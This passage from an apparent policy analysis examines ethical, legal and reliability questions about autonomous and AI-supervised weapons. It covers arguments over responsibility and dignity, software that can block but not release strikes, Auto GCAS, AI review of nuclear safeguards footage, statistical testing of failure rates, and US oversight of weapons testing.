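The other main reply compares the weapon with artillery. A commander who orders shelling knows that some shells will land off target, and is still responsible for the order. Sparrow accepts this for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, including missiles that choose a target after launch. He thinks a more autonomous weapon would be different because its errors would come from its own choices, based on something like beliefs and desires. But he says the nature of this autonomy must remain "somewhat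 mysterious", which leaves it unclear which weapons his argument covers. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the same journal, rejects his argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

The comparison with artillery largely holds for present weapons. Gunners know from tests roughly how widely their shells scatter. Similarly, a commander who knows how often the patrol drone produces false positives in a similar town can weigh that risk and answer for taking it. Launching the drone without finding out is itself a serious fault, so the commander is still responsible in that case. The problem arises less often with the missile gun, because its targets are easier to specify and test. Sparrow's remaining objection is mostly practical. Investigators need records, and the blame may be spread over so many people that, as Heyns warns, in effect nobody is responsible.

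### Whether a machine can respect the person it kills

Heyns argues that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong even if it hits only lawful targets and someone is accountable for its actions. In his view, a lawful target still has a right to dignity, which means being treated as an individual and not as an object. Respecting that right requires a person to consider whether killing is necessary in each case. A machine cannot do this because it does not understand what a life is worth.

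Heyns also adopts a related argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro, that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, and so cannot delegate that authority to a machine. Heyns compares autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences. Many lawyers think these sentences violate the right to life because the legislature decides in advance that everyone in some category must die, and no judge considers the particular person. A programmer who writes a target profile also decides in advance about a category of people, much as the legislature does.

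Heyns also wants to preserve the chance of mercy. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler found a badly damaged American bomber, which he could lawfully have shot down, and escorted it to safety instead. A machine set to attack everything the law allows would have fired. Heller is unpersuaded by this kind of argument, because soldiers who feel compassion also feel fear and hatred, and he thinks that sparing lawful targets can make war less humane.

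The usual reply to the dignity argument is that killing someone with a shell doesn't respect them either. In a 2018 article on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Ariadna Pop tests two meanings of dignity. If dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, then killing them with any weapon violates it, whether a person or a machine fires. If dignity is a high rank that lower beings must respect, then an animal or a virus that kills a person also violates that person's dignity, which seems absurd.

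Sparrow later took up a version of the objection himself. His *Robots and respect* (2016) sets out an ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific settings, but argues that killing in war must still express an attitude towards the enemy as a person. In his view, when an autonomous weapon is used, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. A published reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference from accepted weapons "illusory" and argues that where sending soldiers would be permissible, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect.

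Heyns's partial answer is that before a battery fires, someone has decided that shelling this place at this time is necessary. He requires only that someone deliberate at some point in the process that leads to the attack, not separately over every release of force. But this concession narrows his objection, because a commander who sends the drone against a trench that scouts are watching has deliberated as much as one who orders the trench shelled. The objection is much stronger if the drone searches for a day, because then nobody has considered the particular attacks it makes.

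The dignity argument barely applies to the missile gun, because the gun does not aim at people and Heyns limits his concern to force against human beings. For weapons like the patrol drone, opponents of delegation disagree about how much to rely on dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends stressing the principle that people must make life-and-death decisions, because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes" than other objections. Sharkey (2018) advises against relying on dignity alone, because other weapons compromise it too. That advice is sound for anyone who has to persuade people with a different view of dignity from Heyns's.

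### Judgement that nobody can specify in advance

Opponents have another argument, based on the rule of proportionality, that depends less on moral theory. Someone has to apply the rule to the circumstances of each attack, and the value of a target changes during a battle. Lawyers explain the rule with ideas such as good faith, common sense and what a reasonable commander would do. Heyns doubts that anyone can turn these ideas into a program that gives the right answer in every future case. If nobody can, a machine that makes this judgement will sometimes attack unlawfully.

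Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser extend this beyond proportionality. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, they argue that nobody can codify moral reasoning and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. Systems that learn from examples don't need written rules, which weakens the first argument. But engineers still have to supply examples of correct judgements, and experienced commanders may disagree about which judgements are correct.

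Heller replies that the rules of war mostly follow a "machine logic". They put each person or thing in one of two categories, such as fighter or civilian, usually by what an observer can see. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, and software could learn to recognise either. Heller adds that soldiers can follow the rules only because the rules are this simple.

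This reply is better for distinction than for proportionality, because a camera cannot show whether harm is "excessive". Even for distinction, Heller accepts that people must sometimes judge whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. Bo notes that many states still consider it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

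A person can, however, make the proportionality judgement beforehand if the circumstances will not change much. An officer can decide that stopping any missile aimed at the ship is worth the risk from falling debris, and that judgement will also hold for the next missile. An officer who launches the patrol drone cannot do this, because the circumstances may change before it attacks. Killing a fighter who is guarding a bridge may matter a great deal in the morning but hardly at all after the army has taken the bridge, and by then the fighter may be among civilians in a queue for bread.

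### When attacks become cheap

The arguments so far concern single attacks, but autonomy could also change the number of attacks. Sparrow writes that militaries are interested in weapons without crews because they let a state fight without losing its own soldiers and are expected to cost less. If fear of casualties and a shortage of trained people now restrain governments, removing these limits will make it easier to start wars and carry out more attacks. Total civilian harm could then rise even if each attack were carried out more carefully.

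Suppose an army carries out 100 attacks a month and kills 20 civilians. It then buys drones that kill half as many civilians per attack but let it carry out 300 attacks a month. The monthly toll rises to 30. The drones would still be an improvement under Arkin's comparison between a soldier and a machine.

Defenders of delegation can reply that missiles and piloted drones already reduce the risk to the side that uses them, so the objection is not specific to machines that decide to fire. Protecting one's own soldiers is also good, and cheap defences may discourage an attack. The reply is right about the risk to soldiers, but delegation also makes larger attacks possible. A thousand piloted drones need a great many pilots. Once software chooses the targets, the main limits are the number of drones and the number of people who match the target profile.

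Sparrow predicted that once one state could field weapons that work without human oversight, all states would have a strong incentive to follow, because human decisions take time and enemies can jam the radio links. The same incentive applies to the missile gun, but the consequences are less worrying because the gun can fire only as often as someone launches a missile at the ship. A fixed limit on the number of attacks by the patrol drone would address the problem of scale more directly than better recognition software.

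### Do the rules of war already require a human decision?

No rule of war explicitly requires a person to approve each attack. Heyns thinks the requirement is implicit. International law forbids "arbitrary" killing, and he agrees with Asaro that a killing is arbitrary if no human deliberated about it. He also thinks the duty to take precautions presupposes a person on the spot who can change the plan at the last minute. Bo supports part of this view. She thinks complying with distinction and proportionality takes more than recognising and classifying objects.

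On the other side, Heller reads the law as requirements about what happens to people in war. He concludes that using a machine is permissible in any situation where it meets those requirements at least as well as soldiers do. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly on the grounds that they could not meet legal standards. Two other lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), opposed the ban in *Out of the Loop*.

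Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack, so it is smaller than it first appears. Heyns himself writes that commanders must assess proportionality for an attack as a whole, not for each engagement within it. The rules place duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, so somebody has to make that decision, but they do not specify how precisely it must fix the time, place and target. In the text they agreed in Geneva in September 2026, states accepted that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", including through measures taken before they use the weapon. The text is not binding, but it is evidence against the claim that states already recognise a duty to approve every shot.

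The most defensible reading is that a person must decide on each attack, that one attack may include many shots, and that the person may decide shortly beforehand if they can foresee the circumstances. An officer who switches on the missile gun during a raid meets this standard. An officer who sends the patrol drone to hunt over a town for a week probably does not. The strikes may happen streets and days apart, with different bystanders each time, so they are hard to describe as one attack that somebody has already judged.

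### Which objections better technology would answer

A decision-maker needs to know whether to wait for a better system or refuse the proposal altogether, and whether adding human approval would help. In the table, "nominal approval" means a person must agree to each attack but lacks the time or information to judge it.

| Objection | Would better technology answer it? | Does it reach nominal approval? | Missile gun | Patrol drone |
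|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine will hit the wrong people | Yes, if tests show it | Yes | Weak over open sea | Strong |
| Nobody can fairly answer for its mistakes | Partly, through known error rates and good records | Yes | Weak | Strong if the error rate is unknown |
| It kills without considering the person | No | Yes | Hardly applies | Strong for long searches |
| Nobody can specify proportionality in advance | Disputed | Yes | Weak if the setting is stable | Strong |
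| It makes attacks cheap | No, and it may make this worse | Partly | Weak | Strong |

Nominal approval does little to answer the objections because each is about what a person contributes to the decision, and here the person contributes almost nothing. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. He asked whether the pilot can still answer for the attack if an icon is wrong. Nominal approval doesn't answer the dignity argument either, because a person who clicks on a box without considering who is inside it has not treated anyone as an individual. It helps a little with the objection about scale, since the army has to employ someone to click, but one person can click hundreds of times a day.

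The remaining objections to the missile gun concern reliability and limits, and its owner can answer them with tests, a closed area and a working off switch. Even someone who rejects the dignity argument has reason to refuse the patrol drone at present, because its users cannot foresee whom it will kill or judge whether its attacks will be proportionate. If engineers eventually showed that such a drone made far fewer mistakes than a well-supported human operator, Heyns would still refuse it but Heller would not. The case for refusing it would then rest mainly on dignity and on the number of attacks it made possible.

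## Letting AI block a weapon but not release it

Most of the objections to the patrol drone concern attacks that no person has considered. They are much weaker if the software cannot start an attack and can only stop or divert one that a person has ordered. A person still chooses every target and answers for the choice. That person can still show the mercy that Heyns wants to preserve, and the software adds a second chance to hold fire.

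### The proposal for "minimally just" AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building such software into weapons and call it "minimally just" AI, or MinAI. It would look for a short list of things attackers must not hit, such as a red cross, a hospital or a person who is surrendering. They contrast it with Arkin's "ethical governor", a module that would judge every proposed attack against the rules of war and the force's own orders. The governor would have to assess proportionality, and Galliott and Scholz think that so much interpretation could introduce fatal errors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, a 2021 paper, describes the narrower idea as a machine that makes only "life" decisions.

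Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a warehouse full of ammunition. The officer's staff check the target and load its coordinates, along with the locations of nearby hospitals and schools. The missile does not search for other targets. But medics moved into the warehouse overnight and spread a large red cross on the roof. As the missile approaches, its software recognises the cross on camera and abandons the attack. The missile then follows a failsafe plan that someone chose beforehand, such as steering into an empty field, and the system logs the block so that people can review it. If the software finds nothing on its list of reasons to abandon an attack, the missile hits the warehouse as ordered.

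In this proposal, the software reacts only to protected things the planners did not expect. If the staff have already seen the red cross and decided it is fake, the attack goes ahead. The block therefore does not stop a commander who misjudges the evidence or attacks a hospital on purpose.

It also does little for people who carry no protected sign. In one of Galliott and Scholz's own examples, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge while a passenger train is crossing. The train has no red cross, so the software would have to recognise trains as well. A family asleep next to the warehouse has no protected sign either. If the software doesn't block an attack, it has only failed to find anything on its list, and an officer should not take that as evidence that the attack is lawful.

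Some items on the list are also much harder to recognise than others. MinAI does not have to judge whether a civilian has joined the fighting, but it still has to recognise surrender, which is a behaviour rather than a printed symbol.

Galliott and Scholz accept that adding the software to an existing weapon would require a new weapons review, the legal check under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Reviewers would have to assess the software's decisions as well as the weapon's range and accuracy.

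### Why a wrong block usually costs less

If people behave as they did before, software that can block a weapon but not release it can only reduce the number of attacks, because every attack that goes ahead is one they would have made anyway. If the software wrongly blocks a strike on a warehouse, the warehouse is still standing and the army can look again and fire another missile, whereas a wrong release may kill people before anyone has looked.

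The relative harm of the two errors also determines how likely it must be that a target is protected before the software should block the weapon. Let *p* be the probability that the target is protected, *H* the harm of hitting a protected target and *C* the harm of missing a lawful one. Blocking is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If hitting the medics would be 99 times as bad as missing the ammunition, the software should block whenever the chance that medics are there exceeds 1%.

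Such a cautious setting will produce many wrong blocks. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 ordered strikes would hit something protected. The software stops 8 of them, but it also stops one in twenty of the other 990, or about 50 lawful strikes. Only about one block in seven is then correct. The wrong blocks may be well worth it for the people protected by the 8 correct ones, but the officers who order the strikes will mostly experience the software as a nuisance and may want to switch it off.

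### When holding fire is dangerous

The calculation changes for a weapon that defends people, such as the gun at the air base, because its crew may not get a second chance to stop an attack drone. When a wrong block is as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. It should be even higher if the drone could kill hundreds of people and the worst wrong shot would bring down a light aircraft with one person aboard. Soldiers who call for an air strike because the enemy is about to overrun them are in a similar position.

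If the base lets its crew override the block, a crew with ten seconds left still can't investigate why the software blocked the weapon, so they will either override it out of habit or lose the time they needed. A narrower block would work better, such as one that locks the gun only while a known friendly aircraft is in the line of fire, because the crew can learn beforehand exactly when it will lock. Broader blocks are best suited to planned attacks on targets that will still be there the next day.

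### Imitated signs and machine-readable emblems

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store to make the software abandon a lawful attack. Galliott and Scholz reply that the rules of war forbid this trick, and that analysts could check suspicious signs with the Red Cross. Such checks would help in planning the next strike, but they would take too long for a missile seconds from its target.

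Image recognition adds another risk, because software can be misled by changes that a person would ignore. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear on stop signs, and a program classified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team found no errors when the software had to locate the sign in a wider scene first, instead of receiving a cropped picture. This makes the first result less alarming, but Galliott and Scholz still call for more research. Software could also fail to recognize a real red cross on a hospital.

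A sign that software could authenticate would be harder to fake. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) notes that by the 1970s the ICRC considered a visual emblem alone insufficient. Some medical ships and aircraft now also identify themselves by light and radio signals. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) suggests also giving medical units and wounded soldiers an authenticated signal that autonomous weapons could detect on several frequencies.

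The ICRC's own project, the digital emblem, marks the servers and data of hospitals and aid organisations, rather than their buildings, so that someone attacking a network can see that the rules of war protect them. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Microsoft backs Red Cross digital emblem initiative* that the machine-readable signal should make these systems easier to recognise, verify and avoid. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the organisation chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem. This uses chains of certificates, which ICRC (2022) compares to those behind the padlock symbol in a web browser. D'Cunha and Vignati add that an attacker must be able to check the emblem without revealing that anyone is looking, since few attackers would use a check that gave them away.

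Geneva Solutions reported in July 2026 that the emblem was entering its operational phase, but that it was unclear whether armed forces and hackers would respect it. The emblem would not help the missile in the example, because the missile's camera cannot read a certificate on a hospital's server. A similar emblem for buildings would make forgery harder, but it could prove only who had issued it, not whether soldiers were firing from the hospital's roof.

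### A crew that checks less

The argument that blocking can only reduce the number of attacks depends on people remaining as careful as before. Suppose that a staff's checks stop 90 out of every 100 strikes that would hit something protected, and that the software stops 80% of the rest. Only two then get through, compared with ten without the software. If the staff come to rely on the software and stop only 40, the software stops 48 of the remaining 60. Twelve then get through, two more than when the staff worked without it.

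Galliott and Scholz warn that people who rely on more complex systems for difficult decisions may lose their moral skills. The same could happen with MinAI, especially if officers begin to order riskier strikes because they expect the software to catch mistakes. A reviewer should therefore measure how many wrong strikes get past the staff and the software together, and compare this with the number that got through before the software was introduced.

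### A machine that overrides fighter pilots

Fighter pilots already fly with a system that can override them, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are unconscious, disoriented or too busy to notice the danger. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), a paper by the system's developers, reports that such crashes caused a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over 40 years.

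The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning. The warnings also had to come early enough for conscious pilots to react, and pilots found them so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

Auto GCAS uses GPS to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard. When that path is about to touch the mapped terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre itself. The calculation relies on known physics, whereas MinAI would need pattern recognition.

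Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system stays inactive. One reason to put collision prevention last is that pilots can switch the system off, and the FAA VAIL Project points out that it then provides no benefit.

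To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers asked them to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the result as a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop considering a takeover premature and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. The system has to act within that time.

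Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents since late 2014, and the total is probably higher by now. In one case that Air Combat Command describes, a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. On 2 December 2026, Maariv reported an Israeli contract for a system that takes over an F-16 to prevent a crash.

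The system depends on GPS and an accurate map, and its designers aimed to prevent at most 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. A count of saves also leaves out how often the system took over unnecessarily. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. They also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, but they don't report that this happened.

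A missile with software that can block a strike could not just copy Auto GCAS, which leaves the pilot in control in uncertain cases. Under that rule, the missile would go ahead with the strike whenever its software could not confirm the red cross on the roof. This would keep wrong blocks rare, but it would give up the caution that made blocking attractive.

Pilots also have good reasons to accept Auto GCAS that officers would not have with MinAI. No pilot wants to hit the ground, and a conscious pilot can usually see at once whether a takeover was justified. An officer whose strike the software has blocked may still want the warehouse destroyed, and may never learn who was inside. Developers could still borrow the method of measuring how many wrong blocks a system's intended users will tolerate before they switch it off.

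### Cameras that watch nuclear material

AI can also help guard weapons or dangerous material in storage. The clearest examples involve civil nuclear material, which inspectors monitor to make sure nobody diverts it for weapons. The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in 2021. Inspectors have to review the footage, most of which shows nothing of interest.

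The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that European Union inspectors trained to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. It can cut the number of events they review by hand in six months from 700 to 11. The centre, which developed the tool, says that inspectors tested it at length and that it still finds everything that matters.

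People still watch the selected events and check whether they match what the site's operator has declared. They also measure the material. Nuclear Engineering International calls this accounting the basic check, which cameras and seals complement. An inspector may therefore discover that material is missing even if the software did not flag its removal. In a weapons store, software could flag an opened door or a moved crate, but guards would still have to count what was inside.

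Here a missed event is usually worse than a false alarm, which takes an inspector only a few minutes to check, so a summary of an IAEA technical meeting recommends penalising missed events when training such software. To find out what the tool misses, someone has to look at the 689 events it sets aside. A random sample will reveal a frequent error but probably not a rare one. If one of those events were a theft, a sample of 50 would have about a 7% chance of including it. Inspectors could learn more by mixing in recordings of staged removals and counting how many the software flags.

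## Showing that the system is reliable enough

Nuclear inspectors can test their software by staging removals of material and counting how many it flags. A commander considering an AI-supervised weapon needs similar evidence, but a manufacturer may offer only a single figure, such as "98% accurate". Software can be 98% accurate even if most of its proposals are wrong.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

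Suppose a decision-support system searches drone video of a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The system nominates 293 vehicles, and only 95 of those nominations, about one in three, are correct. The manufacturer can still claim 98% accuracy, because the software puts 9,797 of the 10,000 vehicles in the correct category. Software that never flagged anything would score 99% by that measure.

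The wrong nominations outnumber the right ones because there are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one. Statisticians call the share of military vehicles the base rate. On a road behind the front where half of 10,000 vehicles are military, the same software would make 4,750 correct nominations and 100 wrong ones, so 98% would be correct. A test on a range full of tanks can therefore mislead a commander who wants to use the system in a city.

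To make 95% of the nominations correct in the original region, engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags fortyfold, from 2% to about 0.05%. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and flags those above a cutoff, so engineers could also raise the cutoff. The software might then flag 70 of the military vehicles and only 20 civilian ones. Nearly four in five nominations would be correct, but the software would miss 30 military vehicles instead of 5.

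The best cutoff depends on what happens after a nomination. If analysts only use the list to decide where to point a better camera, 198 wrong entries waste their time, but if a weapon fires at everything on the list, they could lead to 198 attacks on civilians. A human reviewer may stop some of these attacks, but how many has to be measured separately.

The risk of a wrong flag also depends on how often the system looks at each vehicle. If it had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging a car on each drone pass, it would have an 18% chance of flagging that car at least once in ten passes. In practice, the errors are likely to cluster on certain vehicles. A farmer's lorry carrying a long pipe may look like a rocket launcher on every pass, while an ordinary hatchback never does. A few people then face a much higher risk than the 2% average, and they have no way of knowing about it.

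### How many tests a claim needs

If a tester puts a system through many trials and sees no failures, the system probably does not fail often, but it may still fail sometimes. If it fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, that chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

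| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

If the system fails once during testing, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, instead of 3,000, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. At that confidence level, a system that doesn't meet the standard can still pass by luck. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a system with a true failure rate of one in 1,000, about one of them would get through 3,000 trials without a failure.

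The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one video of a lorry are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If engineers repair the software after a failure and repeat the same trials, a clean run mainly shows that they have fixed the cases they already knew about. They need new trials to find out whether they have fixed anything else.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. A computer that runs one simulated engagement per second can finish three million in five weeks. But these trials measure the failure rate in the simulator, and the rate on the battlefield may be higher if the simulator leaves out fog, dirty lenses or a wedding convoy. Testers can use simulation to search widely for failures, then use field trials to check whether the simulator correctly predicts what the real system does.

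### How nuclear engineers deal with very rare failures

American nuclear weapons must meet safety limits too strict to verify by counting accident-free trials. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, gives the limits that apply before a weapon receives the signals that prepare it to detonate. In normal conditions, which include the heat, cold and minor knocks of storage and transport, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as an aircraft crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.

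In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, traces these limits to a 1968 standard by Carl Walske, an assistant to the defence secretary. Sandia's safety engineers soon concluded that they could not calculate whether existing weapons met it, because too few had been in accidents and surviving several fires did not show that a weapon would survive the next one. When the engineers burned and crushed components, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and switches closed that should have stayed open.

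The designers responded by making weapons that become harmless in an accident, even one nobody has foreseen. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch in the barrier responds only to a complicated signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If a fire gets hot enough to threaten the barrier, an essential part fails first, so the weapon cannot detonate.

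This design also reduces the amount of testing needed. If two safety subsystems each fail in one of every 1,000 accidents, and they fail independently, both will fail in only one accident in a million. Engineers can then test each subsystem thousands of times instead of testing the whole weapon millions of times. Weaver warns that multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which gets harder to ensure as a system becomes more complex.

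In 1961, an American bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single switch prevented it from detonating. Multiplying the four mechanisms' small probabilities of failure would have made the bomb seem much safer than it was, because one event defeated three of them together.

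The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a gun fires only if two recognition programs agree, and each wrongly identifies a target once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, both will be wrong once in a million cases. But if engineers trained both programs on the same pictures, and a tenth of each program's errors occur in a kind of fog that makes both fail, they will be wrong together at least once in 10,000 cases, which is a hundred times more often than if they failed independently.

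A better backup for a recognition program is a safeguard that works differently. At the air base, a metal stop could prevent the gun from pointing at the control tower, whatever the software outputs. Fog and bad training data would not affect the stop, and an engineer could inspect it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because their criteria cover accidental detonation before arming, not whether an authorised weapon hits the right target. A stored nuclear weapon is also safe if it does nothing, while a base's gun that does nothing may let an attack drone through. Weaver describes a conflict in nuclear weapons called "Always/Never". A weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never otherwise, but each added safeguard is another part that might stop it from working. With an AI-supervised weapon, this conflict arises in every decision to fire or hold fire. Designers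 can use independent safeguards against a few of the worst outcomes, but they can't make the whole decision passively safe.

### When test results no longer apply

A failure rate describes how a system performs in the conditions where it was tested. Suppose engineers measured the vehicle-search system in summer and the army uses it in winter. If snow lowers the detection rate from 95% to 80% and raises the rate of false flags from 2% to 6%, the system will make 80 correct nominations and 594 wrong ones. About one in eight nominations will then be correct, instead of one in three, even though the software is unchanged and the original test figures are still accurate for summer.

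The way testers present a picture can change the result, as it did in the two stop-sign experiments that Galliott and Scholz describe. A reviewer who saw only one of those results would have learned little about how the software would perform on a road.

Enemies make the problem worse because, unlike the weather, they respond to the system. An army that keeps losing lorries to drones will change how it moves supplies. If it switches to ordinary vans, military and civilian vehicles will look more alike, and software that worked well in the first month may endanger civilians in the third. Testers therefore cannot measure a weapon's failure rate once and assume it will stay the same throughout a long war.

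A system's data can also go out of date while its software stays the same. A map may still show a barracks in a building that now houses displaced families, or records may still list trucks as military after the army has sold them to farmers. A test that uses the same outdated records will not reveal the error, because the system's answer will match the tester's, so someone has to check the records against what is there now.

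A software update that fixes one error can introduce another, so the old version's 3,000 clean trials do not automatically count for the new one. Engineers can reasonably keep most of the evidence if they change only the colour of a menu, but if they retrain the recognition program, its response to any input may change, and they should treat it as a new system until tests show otherwise.

Finally, many weapons may run the same software. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a failure rate of one in 1,000 per day. If the failures are unrelated, the army will see about one a day and can investigate each as it occurs. If they all have the same cause, such as the first heavy snow, the army may see none for years and then 1,000 in a day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but the second gives no early warning. Failure-free trials in good weather would not distinguish the two cases, even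 with many drones.

### What American rules require

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons addresses most of these problems. Systems must work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use practicable countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, which try a weapon in the conditions of its intended use, the armed forces must keep collecting data and test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

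These officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, since a known fault is dangerous until it is fixed. But it makes the testing rules harder to meet, because every quick correction makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete. An army that updates its drones weekly will have to rely heavily on automated tests, which the directive requires whenever feasible.

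The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, and it rejects the lowest possible risk as a goal because a weapon could achieve that by never firing. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single maximum failure rate for all weapons would make little sense, because a mistaken shot would probably do more harm in a town than over empty sea. But if a particular weapon has no maximum of its own, its test team can report any result as acceptable.

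Congress may turn some of this policy into law. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would set criteria for testing autonomous weapons and military AI, require systems to record how they select targets, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so studying them could help investigators find a shared fault before it kills anyone. The House committee's version is less specific, and Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate text will win final passage.

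Other recent policy is meant to speed up approval. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems signed on 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told approving officials to reuse test results from other parts of the armed forces. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

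There is a good case for reusing test results when a system is put to the same use at another base. Repeating identical tests wastes time, and delay can leave a base undefended against drones. The danger is treating different uses as the same. A gun that passed its tests at a desert base with closed airspace may do the same job at a base beside a civilian airport, but the objects it could wrongly shoot at are different. A reviewer at the second base should accept the desert results for the aiming mechanism and ask for new tests of target identification.

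### Who checks the tests

The American armed forces test their own weapons, and the Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests of selected programmes. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of scandals, including one over failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office matters for AI-supervised weapons because the directive requires it to oversee standards for realistic tests and judge whether the systems on its list have met them.

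In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not help the department deliver the best systems quickly.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, lists the office's authorised civilian posts by area. They total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the same audit, puts the starting figure at 126. Either way, the number of posts had partly recovered by January but remained well below its starting level. Posts for land warfare fell from 19 to 4, then rose only to 5. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from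 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

The GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's argument. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As quoted in the lawmakers' letter, the auditors saw a greater risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Such a shortfall is particularly dangerous in a learned system, because an officer can't find it by inspecting the weapon.

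The budget has changed less than the staff so far. The *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), lists $348.7 million for the operational test account in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, a fall of under 4%. The letter's figure of an almost 80% budget cut therefore does not match what Congress enacted for 2026. For 2027, however, the administration has requested only $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. This was still a request in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the White House was seeking exemptions in another stopgap funding bill.

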